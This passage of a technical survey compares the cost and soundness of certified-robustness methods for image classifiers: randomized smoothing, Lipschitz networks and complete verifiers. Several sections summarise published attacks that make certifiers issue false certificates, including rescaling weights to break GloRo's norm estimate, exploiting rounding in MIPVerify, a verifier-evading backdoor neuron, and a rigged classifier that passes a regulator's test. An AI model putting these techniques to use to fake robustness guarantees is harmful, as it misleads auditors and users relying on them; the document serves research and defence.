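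A larger σ reduces the number of samples needed to certify a given radius, but it also lowers accuracy somewhat. A radius of 1.0 is 4σ when σ is 0.25 and 2σ when σ is 0.5, so the minimum falls from 218,000 samples to 301.

### Stopping early

A fixed budget of 100,000 samples is more than most images need. For example, if the classifier assigns 90% of an image's noisy copies to the top class, about 350 samples are usually enough to determine whether the radius is at least 1σ.

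The operator cannot recompute the usual bound after every batch and stop once it is high enough, because each check adds another chance that a lucky run produces a false bound. Instead, the operator can fix a few stages in advance and divide α among them. With three stages, the minimum number of samples needed to certify a radius of 4σ rises by only 16%, since it depends on α only through its logarithm. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2021) certifies in stages for a radius chosen beforehand and reports using up to 55 times fewer samples. This procedure determines only whether the image is robust at that radius, which is enough to compute certified accuracy at a benchmark radius.

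Voráček instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of lower bounds that all hold at once with probability 1 − α. The operator can check the bound after any number of samples and stop once it is high enough.

A third approach, from *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021), chooses the number of samples for each image based on how much radius the operator is willing to lose. It made certification on ImageNet more than four times faster while reducing the radius by at most 0.10.

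*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* compares these methods on an A100 with σ = 0.5 and networks trained on noisy images. The accuracies are certified at an L2 radius of 0.5 and given in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, time | CIFAR-10, accuracy | ImageNet, time | ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 100,000 samples | 9.8 s | 41.4 | 123.5 s | 45.4 |
| Input-specific sampling | 6.6 s | 39.3 | 109.9 s | 41.0 |
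| Confidence sequence | 1.2 s | 40.9 | 24.9 s | 45.6 |
| Ensemble | 9.2 s | 48.4 | 120.3 s | 50.1 |

The confidence sequence was five to eight times faster with almost no loss of accuracy. Input-specific sampling reduced the time on ImageNet by only 11%, far less than its paper reports, probably because the settings differed. The time saved by such methods depends heavily on how much precision the operator gives up.

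### Ensembles and reuse

More samples improve the estimate of the vote share but do not raise the share itself. Horváth and colleagues raise it by averaging the scores of several networks that differ only in their random seed. If the networks' errors under noise have correlation ζ, averaging k networks multiplies the variance of the margin by (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k. For a two-class problem with a roughly Gaussian margin, the certified radius is σ times the margin's mean divided by its standard deviation. With ζ = 0.8, ten networks would increase the radius by about 10%, and no number of networks could increase it by more than 12%. In their experiments, ensembles of 3 to 10 networks raised the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over the best single member.

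An ensemble of ten networks normally takes ten times the computation of one. Horváth and colleagues run a small subset first, and the rest only when the subset disagrees. If the first three of ten networks agree on 90% of noisy copies, each copy takes 3.7 runs on average. The certificate stays valid because the smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, including one that stops early.

Results can also carry over between similar models, such as a certified network and its compressed version. If the new network disagrees with the old one on at most 1% of an image's noisy copies, the winning class's share falls by at most one percentage point. Agreement on all of 688 sampled copies is enough to establish that 1% limit at α = 0.001. A share of 0.95 then falls to 0.94 at worst, which reduces the certified radius from 1.64σ to 1.55σ. The estimates of the original share and of the disagreement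 can each be wrong, so their error probabilities add up. Ugare and colleagues' incremental certification similarly reuses information across related classifiers, but it still needs noisy runs for every image.

### Replacing the samples with a trained network

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) moves the sampling to before deployment. It estimates the vote shares for every training image from 10,000 noisy copies, then trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict those shares from the clean image. A correction, computed once on held-out images, lowers the surrogate's top share before that share is used in the radius formula. Each certificate then takes one run of the surrogate.

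On four image datasets, the share of images this method certified was within 0.84 percentage points of the share sampling certified. It used less total computation than 10,000-sample certification after 50,000 to 100,000 queries. These break-even points match the sizes of the training sets because preparing one training image takes as many network runs as issuing one certificate. Adaptive sampling methods used 5,900 to 7,300 runs per CIFAR-10 image, so this method needed about 200,000 queries to break even with them.

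The guarantee is much weaker than CERTIFY's, however. The main experiments allow a failure probability of 0.25, compared with the usual 0.001. This probability is also an average over images like those in the held-out set, while CERTIFY's holds for each image separately, including one an attacker has chosen. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, but the operator deploys the surrogate. The two are not guaranteed to agree on an attacked image, because it is not a random draw from the held-out distribution.

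### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS) needs neither the noisy runs nor the noisy training. Its 2026 paper reports 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 certificate instead of 9.8, and 10.8 seconds per ImageNet certificate instead of 123.5. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer without a suitable graphics processor, the time for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4.

The procedure has four steps:

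1. Run the network once on the clean image and compute the slope of its last hidden layer with respect to the input.
2. Treat that layer as linear, so that Gaussian noise in the image produces Gaussian noise in the class scores.
3. Replace the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over lists of probabilities.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the predicted class comes first, and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound and the usual radius formula.

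A certificate requires a proven lower bound on the vote share, and step 2 does not supply one. Step 2 is a first-order Taylor approximation, which the paper justifies for small noise without giving an error bound. But the noise is not small, since with σ = 0.5 a typical noise vector has a length of about 28 on CIFAR-10 and 194 on ImageNet.

A linear approximation can produce an invalid radius. In the two-input example network, the output is flat at (−2, 0), so the approximation implies that noise never changes the answer. With σ = 1, and ignoring LBS's allowance for uncertain weights, all 100,000 samples would agree and the radius would be about 3.8. This is too large because the smoothed classifier gives the other answer at a point 3.5 away. The true vote share gives a valid radius of 2.9.

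The paper proves a bound for step 3 on the distance between the Gaussian-based distribution and the Dirichlet one. That bound contains an unspecified constant, and the algorithm does not subtract anything from the vote share to allow for it. The Clopper–Pearson bound in step 4 covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, so drawing more samples makes the estimate more precise but does not correct any error from step 3.

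The paper's results suggest that the error is very large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, with σ = 0.5, ordinary sampling certified 8.4% of images at radius 0 and none at radius 1.0, while LBS certified 85.4% and 75.2%. A radius of 1.0 at this noise level means that the network gives at least 97.7% of noisy copies the same class, and 100,000 real samples would almost certainly reveal such a majority. Nearly all of the LBS certificates at radius 1.0 must therefore be false for the smoothed classifier. Training on noisy images, which greatly helps real smoothing, slightly lowered LBS's certified accuracy.

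LBS is better understood as a fast estimate, although *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* claims that it gives formal guarantees. The confidence sequence does give valid certificates, and it took only half a second longer than LBS on CIFAR-10.

### Lipschitz layers at prediction time

A Lipschitz certificate needs only the margin from the run that makes the prediction. In the segmentation experiment by Massena and colleagues, smoothing was about 2,000 times slower by the time its results surpassed those of the Lipschitz bound. But a Lipschitz network may run slower than an ordinary network of the same size, depending on whether the designer can store the finished weights.

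LipNeXt and networks with orthogonal dense layers can store their computed weight matrices, so prediction uses plain matrix multiplications. For layers that work in the Fourier domain, such as Cayley convolutions, storing the weights as an ordinary convolution saves nothing because the resulting filter is generally as large as the image. On CIFAR-10, that means 1,024 weights per pair of channels, compared with 9 for a 3 by 3 filter. Storing the matrix for each frequency avoids recomputing it, but prediction still requires the Fourier transforms.

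An SOC layer with six terms after the identity runs six 3 by 3 convolutions, which apply 54 weights per pair of channels. Merging them would give one 13 by 13 filter with 169 weights, so repeating the small ones takes less computation. Either way, the layer needs several times as much computation as an ordinary convolution.

### Training

Training on noisy images takes about as much computation per step as ordinary training, but each noise level σ needs its own network. According to Carlini and colleagues, this is why earlier work tried only three noise levels. A pretrained diffusion model avoids this problem because it handles any noise level. Salman and colleagues' adversarial training takes more computation because every attack step runs the network forward and backward on several noisy copies of each image. Two attack steps and a weight update, each on four copies, would take 12 times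 the computation of a normal training step.

Certified training adds the computation of interval bounds, which takes about as much compute as two runs of the network, and usually an attack. Tuning can take more compute than training, because comparing the trained networks requires verifying each one. For one method, this verification took Kaulen and colleagues over 1,300 hours.

Most Lipschitz networks recompute their constrained weights at every training step. Fourier-domain layers such as Cayley layers need a matrix inverse at every frequency, so the work grows with image size. Hu and colleagues reduced this work in LipNeXt to at most five matrix multiplications per update, plus one computationally heavy matrix factorisation per epoch. Multiplying two matrices of width 2,048 takes as much work as sending 2,048 feature vectors through the layer. For a batch of 256 images with 64 positions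 each, five multiplications would add roughly 20% to the layer's forward and backward passes, and less for larger batches. Generated images add more work than this, since using three for every real image makes each epoch four times as long.

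## Software errors that invalidate certificates

Every certificate relies on a theorem about real numbers, but the program that computes the certificate uses rounded numbers. Single-precision numbers, a common format for neural networks, have about seven significant digits, and double-precision numbers have about sixteen. The computer rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, (10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ gives 0, while (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 gives 1.

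Rounding affects both the certifier and the network it certifies, and programming mistakes can cause further errors. Researchers have produced false certificates for all four methods. Most known cases require someone to deliberately design the network or choose the input.

### Why power iteration inflates the radius

A Lipschitz certificate divides the margin by a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, so a bound that is too small gives a radius that is too large. GloRo, the 2021 method that adds a "not certified" class, multiplies the layers' spectral norms to get this bound. Its code estimates each norm by power iteration, which starts from a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, where M is the weight matrix. This turns v toward the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is ‖Mv‖/‖v‖.

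The spectral norm is the largest value this ratio can take, so the estimate can only approach it from below. Consider a layer that doubles x1 and halves x2, whose norm is 2. From a start of (1, 1), the estimate is 1.46 at first, 1.996 after one step and 1.99999 after two. A program that used the first value would return a radius 37% too large. From a start of (0, 1), the estimate would stay at 0.5 at every step, although a random start almost never has x1 exactly equal to 0.

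Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It replaces the matrix M with MᵀM n times, computes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and takes the 2ⁿ-th root. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, so it is at least as large as the largest of them. Each repetition squares the singular values, so the largest soon makes up nearly all of the sum. For the same layer, the estimates are 2.06, 2.002 and 2.000004. Stopping early makes the radius slightly too small, which loses some certificates but never produces a false one.

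### Flaws in the GloRo code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three further ways to make the published GloRo code issue false certificates.

The most damaging flaw is in the code's power iteration, which divides v by its length after each step to keep the numbers in a reasonable range. The code adds 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. If a layer's weights are so small that the length is below 10⁻⁹, this addition makes v shrink at every step, and the estimated norm shrinks with it.

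An attacker can create this situation in any ReLU network without biases. Halving all the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next leaves the predictions unchanged. Tobler and colleagues did this repeatedly to the last two layers of an ordinary MNIST network. The GloRo code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58. But they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified digits, so at most 13% of the 10,000 test digits could have been robust. Anyone could publish such a network online and advertise its certified accuracy.

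Another flaw is that when the code looks for the runner-up, it excludes every class tied with the winner instead of only the winner. If all the scores are equal, no runner-up remains and the code certifies the prediction at every radius, although the input lies exactly on the decision boundary. Gradient descent can find such inputs, and Tobler and colleagues found them for networks trained on three datasets.

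The last flaw comes from rounding alone. When the weights were near 10⁻³⁸, the smallest magnitude that single precision represents at full accuracy, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of 0, which implies an infinite radius.

#### Orthogonal layers

Certifying a network with orthogonal layers does not require estimating a norm, but the certificate is valid only if the stored weights are orthogonal. LipNeXt's optimizer keeps them only approximately orthogonal between resets, and Brau and colleagues point out that its use of reduced precision makes the certificate depend on the arithmetic of the whole training pipeline. An operator can check the finished weights with one matrix multiplication per layer, because the squared spectral norm of a matrix W is at most 1 plus the Frobenius norm of WᵀW − I.

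Running the network also introduces rounding error. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, estimate this error at around 10⁻⁸ per layer in single precision, and a small Lipschitz constant keeps later layers from magnifying it much. In a common 16-bit format, rounding a score near 1 can shift it by 0.0005. That is small compared with the margin of 0.2 that a 1-Lipschitz network needs to certify a radius of 36/255, but rounding in many layers could increase the error.

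### Verifiers at the edge of a proof

A complete verifier certifies an image even if the smallest margin in the ball is only just above zero, where rounding can change the answer. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to obtain false proofs from MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on a commercial integer-programming solver. They started from an image that MIPVerify had proved robust and followed three steps:

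1. Dim the image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the perturbed image with the smallest margin.
3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to that image, keeping it inside the ball, until the network returns a different class.

Tests of the attack used 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five ways of computing the same convolutions in PyTorch. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. The Winograd algorithm, which has larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the successes.

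The networks in this experiment had ordinary adversarial training, so the attacker chose only the input. However, the dimmed images are almost exactly at the limit of what the verifier can prove, and few natural images are that close to it. Errors of this size would therefore probably change a network's certified accuracy very little.

Looser bounds give some accidental protection against false certificates. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove robustness so close to the limit. To get a false certificate from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to design a network. They chose the bias of one neuron so that, in exact arithmetic, the neuron could reach zero but never exceed it. When the network ran, rounding pushed the neuron above zero and changed the predicted class.

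#### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger radius than needed, to allow for rounding error, does not guarantee a valid certificate, because a network's designer can amplify the error as much as they like.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that rounding errors can invalidate a certificate. They built a network with a neuron whose largest value is ω − ω + 1, where ω is more than 2⁵³. The network adds the 1 last, so the neuron can output 1. The solver behind MIPVerify reorders the sum and loses the 1 to rounding, so the verifier calculates that the neuron always outputs 0. Zombori and colleagues tested 8,500 versions of this network with three solvers. MIPVerify always found that every possible input had the same class, although some inputs belonged to the other class.

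Because weights as large as 2⁵³ are easy to notice, Zombori and colleagues spread ω over 20 or 50 layers of moderate weights, and the attack still worked almost every time. They also describe how to attach the neuron to an ordinary MNIST network as a backdoor. The combined network passes verification as the original did, but it behaves as the attacker chooses when the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05.

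More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the whole problem. A verifier that computes ω − ω before adding 1 gets exactly 1. If a phone or graphics card adds the numbers in another order, the neuron outputs 0. A correct proof about the exact network then does not apply to the deployed one. To be safe, a verifier has to allow for every order of operations the deployed network might use.

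#### Incorrect results in the verification competition

In the 2025 edition of the annual competition, an incorrect result lost a tool 150 points, as many as 15 correct results earned, according to Kaulen and colleagues' report. But the organisers usually do not know the right answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must supply it, and the organisers run the network on that input to check. They can therefore detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so their count of incorrect results is a lower bound.

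This check also uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so a proof that is correct for the exact network could be counted as wrong. Some incorrect results have causes other than rounding. For example, NNV's 19 disputed CIFAR-100 proofs may come from its probabilistic method.

### How rounding breaks randomized smoothing

Floating-point rounding can invalidate a smoothing certificate when the noise is added to the image. The theorem depends on the distributions of noisy copies of two nearby images mostly overlapping, and in floating-point arithmetic they may hardly overlap at all. Rounding inside the network cannot invalidate the certificate, because the theorem holds for any base classifier, including a rounded one.

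When a computer adds noise to a pixel value a, the rounded sum can take only certain values, which depend on a. Voráček and Hein used this to test whether a noisy value x came from adding noise to a. Their test subtracts a from x and then adds it back. If x did come from a, the result is almost always exactly x. Otherwise, rounding often changes the last digits.

"Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics" gives an example of a one-dimensional classifier that answers "positive" when subtracting a = 210/255 from x and adding it back in floating-point arithmetic returns exactly x. With σ = 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies of a pass this test, and the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around a. But at 0, which is 0.82 away, 46% of the noisy copies pass, so the smoothed classifier answers "negative" and the certificate is false.

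The same test works on whole images. With σ = 1, a classifier that checks all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image gets a certified radius of 3.81, the largest that 100,000 samples allow. Raising 512 randomly chosen values by one brightness step moves the image by less than 0.09, yet this cuts the predicted class's share of the vote to 20% or less.

Two nearly identical images can have almost no noisy copies in common, because small differences at each pixel multiply across the image. For most pixel values, Voráček and Hein found another value at most two brightness steps away that shares fewer than 99% of its possible noisy results. If half the values in a CIFAR-10 image are replaced this way, the probability that a noisy copy of the original could also have come from the altered image is below 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million.

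Voráček and Hein also proved that a classifier can reach 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images sorted into two classes, even though each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. Such a classifier needs only linear layers and ReLU. A dishonest company could pass a regulator's test by using it on a leaked test set and an ordinary network on all other inputs.

The theorem also requires the base classifier to answer each call independently of earlier ones. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another class afterwards. This requirement matters most when the network is accessed through a remote interface, where the operator cannot inspect how it produces its answers.

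### Random number generators

Smoothing programs usually take their noise from a pseudorandom generator, which uses a fixed rule to expand a short seed into a long sequence. The probability α accounts for unlucky samples from a correct generator, but not for defects in the generator.

If a faulty generator produces noise that is 10% too small, too few noisy copies of an input cross the decision boundary of a linear classifier. For an input at distance d from the boundary, the radius formula then gives d/0.9, which is 11% too large. Drawing more samples would not reduce this error.

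Repeated noise can also invalidate a certificate. If the generator repeats after 1,000 noise vectors, then 100,000 unanimous votes contain only 1,000 independent ones. These support a radius of at most 2.46σ, but CERTIFY would return 3.81σ.

Using the same seed for every prediction also exposes the classifier to attack. An attacker who knows the 100 noise vectors that PREDICT will use can search for an image whose noisy copies mislead the network. The certificate does not prevent this, because it covers the vote over all possible noise. Drawing new, unpredictable noise for each prediction protects against it. The deterministic smoothing method for L1 perturbations avoids the issue because it draws no random samples.

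### What the repairs cost

Tobler and colleagues replaced the GloRo certifier with one written in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs that code meets its specification. The program uses Gram iteration, rounds every square root upward and stores numbers as exact fractions. After 11 iterations, the bound on the norm of a layer with 128 neurons is at most about 0.12% too high. The table gives the certified accuracy, in percent, that each program computes for networks trained with GloRo. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

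| Dataset | L2 radius | GloRo code | Verified certifier | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.41 | 95.40 | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.57 | 79.54 | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.17 | 35.95 | 19 hours |

The flaws therefore made almost no difference for honestly trained networks. The program computes the bounds once per network, on a laptop, and then takes about 8 milliseconds to certify each prediction. Its main limitation is that it accepts only dense ReLU layers without biases, and the CIFAR-10 network classified just 57.7% of clean images correctly. The proof also assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding errors that occur when the network runs.

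Some bound propagation tools account for floating-point error by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, state that it is sound in floating-point arithmetic. Jia and Rinard caution that such guarantees depend on how the deployed network computes its layers, so switching to the Winograd algorithm or to 16-bit hardware can invalidate them.

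Jia and Rinard considered complete verifiers whose solvers use exact fractions, but expected them to be too slow. The proofs would also apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic. A more practical option is to restrict weights and activations to a coarse grid of values, so that the program can round away small errors. Verification of binarized networks, the extreme case with only two possible values, is both sound and complete. However, researchers know much less about how to train such networks to be robust.

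Smoothing can be repaired with the least added computation. Voráček and Hein's corrected procedure adds a negligible amount and works for inputs whose values come from a fixed set, such as ordinary image files. On the image classifiers they tested, its certificates were very similar to those of the standard procedure. The corrected procedure relies on fair coin flips, so a defective random number generator could still invalidate its certificates.

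## When a high-probability certificate can replace a deterministic one

Unlike a deterministic certificate, a smoothing certificate can be false because of unlucky samples even when the software is correct, and the smoothed classifier's predictions in use are also estimated from samples. How much these differences matter depends on the number of inputs, the attacker's access, the consequences of abstaining, and whether any deterministic method can certify a useful radius.

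### What α bounds

The α in Cohen and colleagues' guarantee, usually 0.001, bounds the chance that one run of CERTIFY issues a false certificate. The bound holds for every input, including one that an attacker designed before CERTIFY drew its noise samples.

α does not bound the share of issued certificates that are false. Suppose a tester runs CERTIFY on 10,000 images at a radius so large that only 100 of them get a certificate. The guarantee allows ten false certificates on average over the whole set, and all of them would be among those 100.

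The actual number is probably much smaller, because a false certificate is very unlikely unless the image's true vote share is just below the required share. A radius of 1σ requires a share of 84.1%. With 100,000 samples, an image whose true share is 83% would need a vote count more than 12 standard deviations above its mean to be falsely certified at that radius. Even an image just below the threshold may be safe, because the true radius is often larger than the theorem's.

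False certificates also tend to overstate the radius only slightly. If the true vote share is 90%, the theorem gives 1.28σ, and a one-in-a-million lucky run returns 1.29σ. The excess is larger when the votes are unanimous. Such a run can then return 3.81σ where the theorem would give 3.64σ.

### Many inputs at once

With α = 0.001, the chance that all certificates in a test on 10,000 images are true may be as low as 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%. To be 99.9% confident that every certificate is true, the tester must set α to 0.001/10,000, or 10⁻⁷. The 10,000 chances of error then add up to at most 0.001, whether or not the errors are independent.

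A test report rarely needs this much, because it states only the share of images certified. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction for that share. If CERTIFY certifies a share Y of m test images at some radius, then with probability 1 − ρ the true share is at least

(Y − α − √(2α(1 − α)·ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)) / (1 − α).

With α and ρ both at 0.001, the correction lowers a certified accuracy of 61% on 10,000 images to 60.8%, and one of 49% on 500 images to 48.0%. The correction matters more for very low figures, such as those at the largest radii in a plot. It lowers a certified accuracy of 1% on 10,000 images to 0.76%, about a quarter less.

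### What a smaller α costs

In the LipNeXt paper, Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, where guarantees "must be absolute". They add that a lower rate would require significantly more noisy copies of each image. Brau and colleagues also list the extra computation needed for higher confidence as a drawback.

Running CERTIFY twice with independent noise and keeping the smaller radius lowers the error rate. That radius is too large only if both runs were wrong. If each run has an error probability of at most α = 0.001, the probability that both are wrong is at most one in a million, so doubling the computation makes the error bound a thousand times smaller. In general, the number of samples needed for a given radius grows with the logarithm of 1/α.

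The table shows the effect of using a lower α in a single run. The second and third columns give the certified radius from 100,000 samples for a unanimous vote and a 90% vote, respectively. The last column gives the number of unanimous votes needed to keep the radius at 3.81σ.

| α | Radius, unanimous vote | Radius, 90% vote | Votes needed for 3.81σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.81σ | 1.265σ | 100,000 |
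| 10⁻⁵ | 3.68σ | 1.259σ | 167,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3.60σ | 1.254σ | 233,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.53σ | 1.249σ | 300,000 |

Lowering α from 0.001 to 10⁻⁹ makes the bound on false certificates a million times smaller. With the usual 100,000 samples, this reduces the certified radius by at most about 7% on an image with a unanimous vote and about 1% on an image with a 90% vote. Taking three times as many samples avoids the loss. When Cohen and colleagues varied α for an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, the certified accuracy changed very little.

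The LipNeXt paper's argument therefore applies more to the default α than to smoothing itself. The paper is right that α cannot be zero and that smoothing takes a great deal of computation, but nearly all of that computation is already needed at α = 0.001. In their earlier paper on CHORD LiResNet, Hu and colleagues also mention the 0.1% error rate and the computation, and call the computation perhaps the more important limitation.

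### Abstention in use

An operator could run CERTIFY on every input that arrives. The guarantee is useful even if an attacker has already altered the input. Because distance is the same in both directions, the smoothed classifier gives the original the same class as the altered copy if the change was smaller than the certified radius.

Running CERTIFY on every input usually takes too much computation, so it is more practical to certify a test set in advance and run PREDICT on live inputs, with perhaps 100 samples each.

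An attacker can then force PREDICT to abstain by moving an image toward the edge of its certified ball. The worst-case formula behind the smoothing theorem gives the distance at which abstentions become common. The table shows the vote share the leading class needs for PREDICT to return it at least 99% of the time, with α = 0.001 and two classes. The last column shows how far inside the certified radius a perturbation must stay to guarantee that share.

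| Samples per prediction | Vote share needed | Reduction in radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77% | 0.73σ |
| 1,000 | 59% | 0.22σ |
| 10,000 | 53% | 0.07σ |
| 100,000 | 51% | 0.02σ |

With σ = 0.5 and 100 samples, an image with a certified radius of 1.0 is safe from forced abstention only for perturbations up to about 0.64. The operator could take more samples whenever PREDICT abstains, but an attacker could then overload the system by sending many borderline images.

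#### When abstaining is safe

Abstention does little harm if a person reviews the unclear cases in time. It is dangerous if the system has to act immediately or lets unclear inputs through by default. For example, if a filter lets through the images it abstains on, an attacker can get a banned image past it by making it abstain.

Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, give two certified radii for a base classifier that can answer "uncertain" when its confidence on a noisy copy of the input is low. These abstentions come from the network's scores, not from a shortage of samples. The first radius guarantees that the prediction stays both the same and confident. The second guarantees only that the system will not confidently return a different class, although it may become uncertain.

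Suppose we treat "uncertain" as an extra class in Cohen and colleagues' formula. If 70% of noisy copies get class A, 5% get class B and 25% are uncertain, then "uncertain" is the runner-up, and A keeps its lead over it for shifts of up to 0.60σ. But the system cannot switch from A to B for shifts of up to 1.08σ.

The second radius, for avoiding a wrong confident answer, can exceed that of a classifier that never abstains. If the same network had to choose a class for the uncertain copies, and 15 of the 25 percentage points went to A and 10 to B, the vote would be 85% to 15% and the radius 1.04σ. Däubener and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, the second radius was up to 20.93% larger than the radius of a model without abstention.

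Deterministic systems may also abstain. If an operator acts only on certified predictions, a Lipschitz network that certifies few images leaves many to be handled some other way. But an ordinary forward pass always gives a definite answer, and no perturbation smaller than the certified radius changes that answer.

### Attackers who repeat queries or know the noise

An attacker who can submit the same image many times gets a new chance of a false certificate on each run. At α = 0.001, the chance of at least one false certificate in 1,000 runs can be as high as 63%. The attacker can also search for an image whose true vote share is just below the threshold, where the chance of a false certificate per run is close to α, although few natural images lie there. To keep the total chance below 0.001 over a million queries, the operator needs α = 10⁻⁹, which takes about three times the samples for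 the same radius. The same reasoning applies to wrong answers from PREDICT.

If the attacker can see the noise before choosing the image, lowering α does not help, because α bounds the probability of a wrong certificate only when the noise is drawn after the image is fixed.

An attacker who can choose the random seed but cannot adjust the image has to try seeds until one gives a lucky result. This takes about 1/α attempts or more, so a smaller α makes the attack much harder. A supplier could similarly run CERTIFY with many seeds and report only the best test result. An auditor can prevent this by drawing the seed after the supplier hands over the network and the list of test images.

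A deterministic certificate does not depend on secrecy or on the number of queries. Its computation gives the same result every time, so an attacker gains nothing from repeated queries except a chance to look for software faults, which can affect both kinds of certificate.

### Two cases

The table lists the conditions for two hypothetical uses. The last row gives the best deterministic certified accuracy at the radius each use requires.

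| Condition | Test report for a photo classifier | Live sorter of small images |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset and L2 radius | ImageNet, 1.0 | CIFAR-10, 36/255 (0.14) |
| When the certificates matter | Before deployment | During use |
| Number of inputs | 1,000 | Millions |
| Attacker's access | None to the test or its noise | Unlimited queries |
| Abstention | Counts as "not certified" | Not acceptable |
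| Best deterministic result | 22.4% | 81.7% |

#### The test report

Smoothing is the better choice for the report because even Salman and colleagues' 2019 classifier certifies 45% of images at this radius, twice LipNeXt's share. The supplier sets α to 10⁻⁶ to be 99.9% confident that all 1,000 certificates are true.

Lowering α from 0.001 to 10⁻⁶ hardly affects the result. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, an image needs 97.87% of the votes for a radius of 1.0 when α is 0.001, and 97.95% when α is 10⁻⁶. Only images with vote shares between these two figures lose their certificates at that radius. Testing on 1,000 images adds a much larger uncertainty, about three percentage points in either direction.

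Certifying the 1,000 images with a ResNet-50 would take about 30 hours on one of the graphics cards that Cohen and colleagues used, which is acceptable for a test done once per model. A deterministic method would lose certificates for more than 200 of these images and, even at the default α, would avoid at most one false certificate on average.

#### The live sorter

For the sorter, the two methods seem similar in certified accuracy. LipNeXt certifies 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.14, and Carlini and colleagues' smoothed classifier probably certifies about 84%. But the sorter has to answer every time, so the smoothed classifier also has to avoid forced abstentions.

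Suppose the smoothed classifier uses σ = 0.25 and 100 samples per prediction. To answer reliably under a perturbation of 0.14, it needs a certified radius of 0.14 + 0.73 × 0.25, or about 0.32. Interpolating between its published results at radii 0.25 and 0.5 gives a certified accuracy of about 75% at 0.32, several points below LipNeXt's.

With 1,000 samples, the required radius falls to 0.20, and smoothing certifies at least 79.3%, again close to LipNeXt. But each answer then takes 1,000 runs of a diffusion model and a classifier, while LipNeXt needs one forward pass, no secret noise and no limit on queries. LipNeXt is therefore the better choice for the sorter, mainly because smoothing sometimes abstains and takes more computation. Smoothing's default error rate of 0.1% matters less because it would be easy to reduce.

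Changing one condition can reverse either conclusion. If the report required an L-infinity radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, deterministic methods would be the better choice, because SortNet certifies about 40% of images and smoothing about 25%. If the sorter had to distinguish 1,000 classes, LipNeXt would certify only 41.2% at radius 0.14, and the operator might prefer smoothing even though it takes more computation and sometimes abstains.

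### What standards ask for

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is an international standard on proving the robustness of neural networks. According to its abstract, it provides a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system. The abstract does not specify a radius or a permitted error probability.

A proof from a complete verifier clearly counts as a formal proof. A smoothing certificate combines a proven theorem with a statistical estimate, so an assessor would have to decide whether it counts too. A supplier can make that decision easier by stating the failure probability α, the number of inputs and the source of the noise, and by keeping the proven and estimated parts separate.

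The standard is also about more than norm balls. *ISO/IEC NP 24029-2*, the original proposal for the standard on the British standards body's website, describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any conditions". Both kinds of certificate cover far less than that. For example, a white sticker of 50 by 50 pixels on a black part of an ImageNet picture changes 7,500 values by 1, which is an L2 distance of about 87. The usual ImageNet certificates cover an L2 ball with a radius of about 1.0. A deterministic proof for that ball gives as little assurance about stickers, fog or rotation as a high-probability one does.

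#### Aviation

The *Concept Paper* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's civil aviation regulator, gives guidance for two levels of machine learning applications. Level 1 covers systems that assist a person, and Level 2 covers teams of people and AI systems. EASA later proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act.

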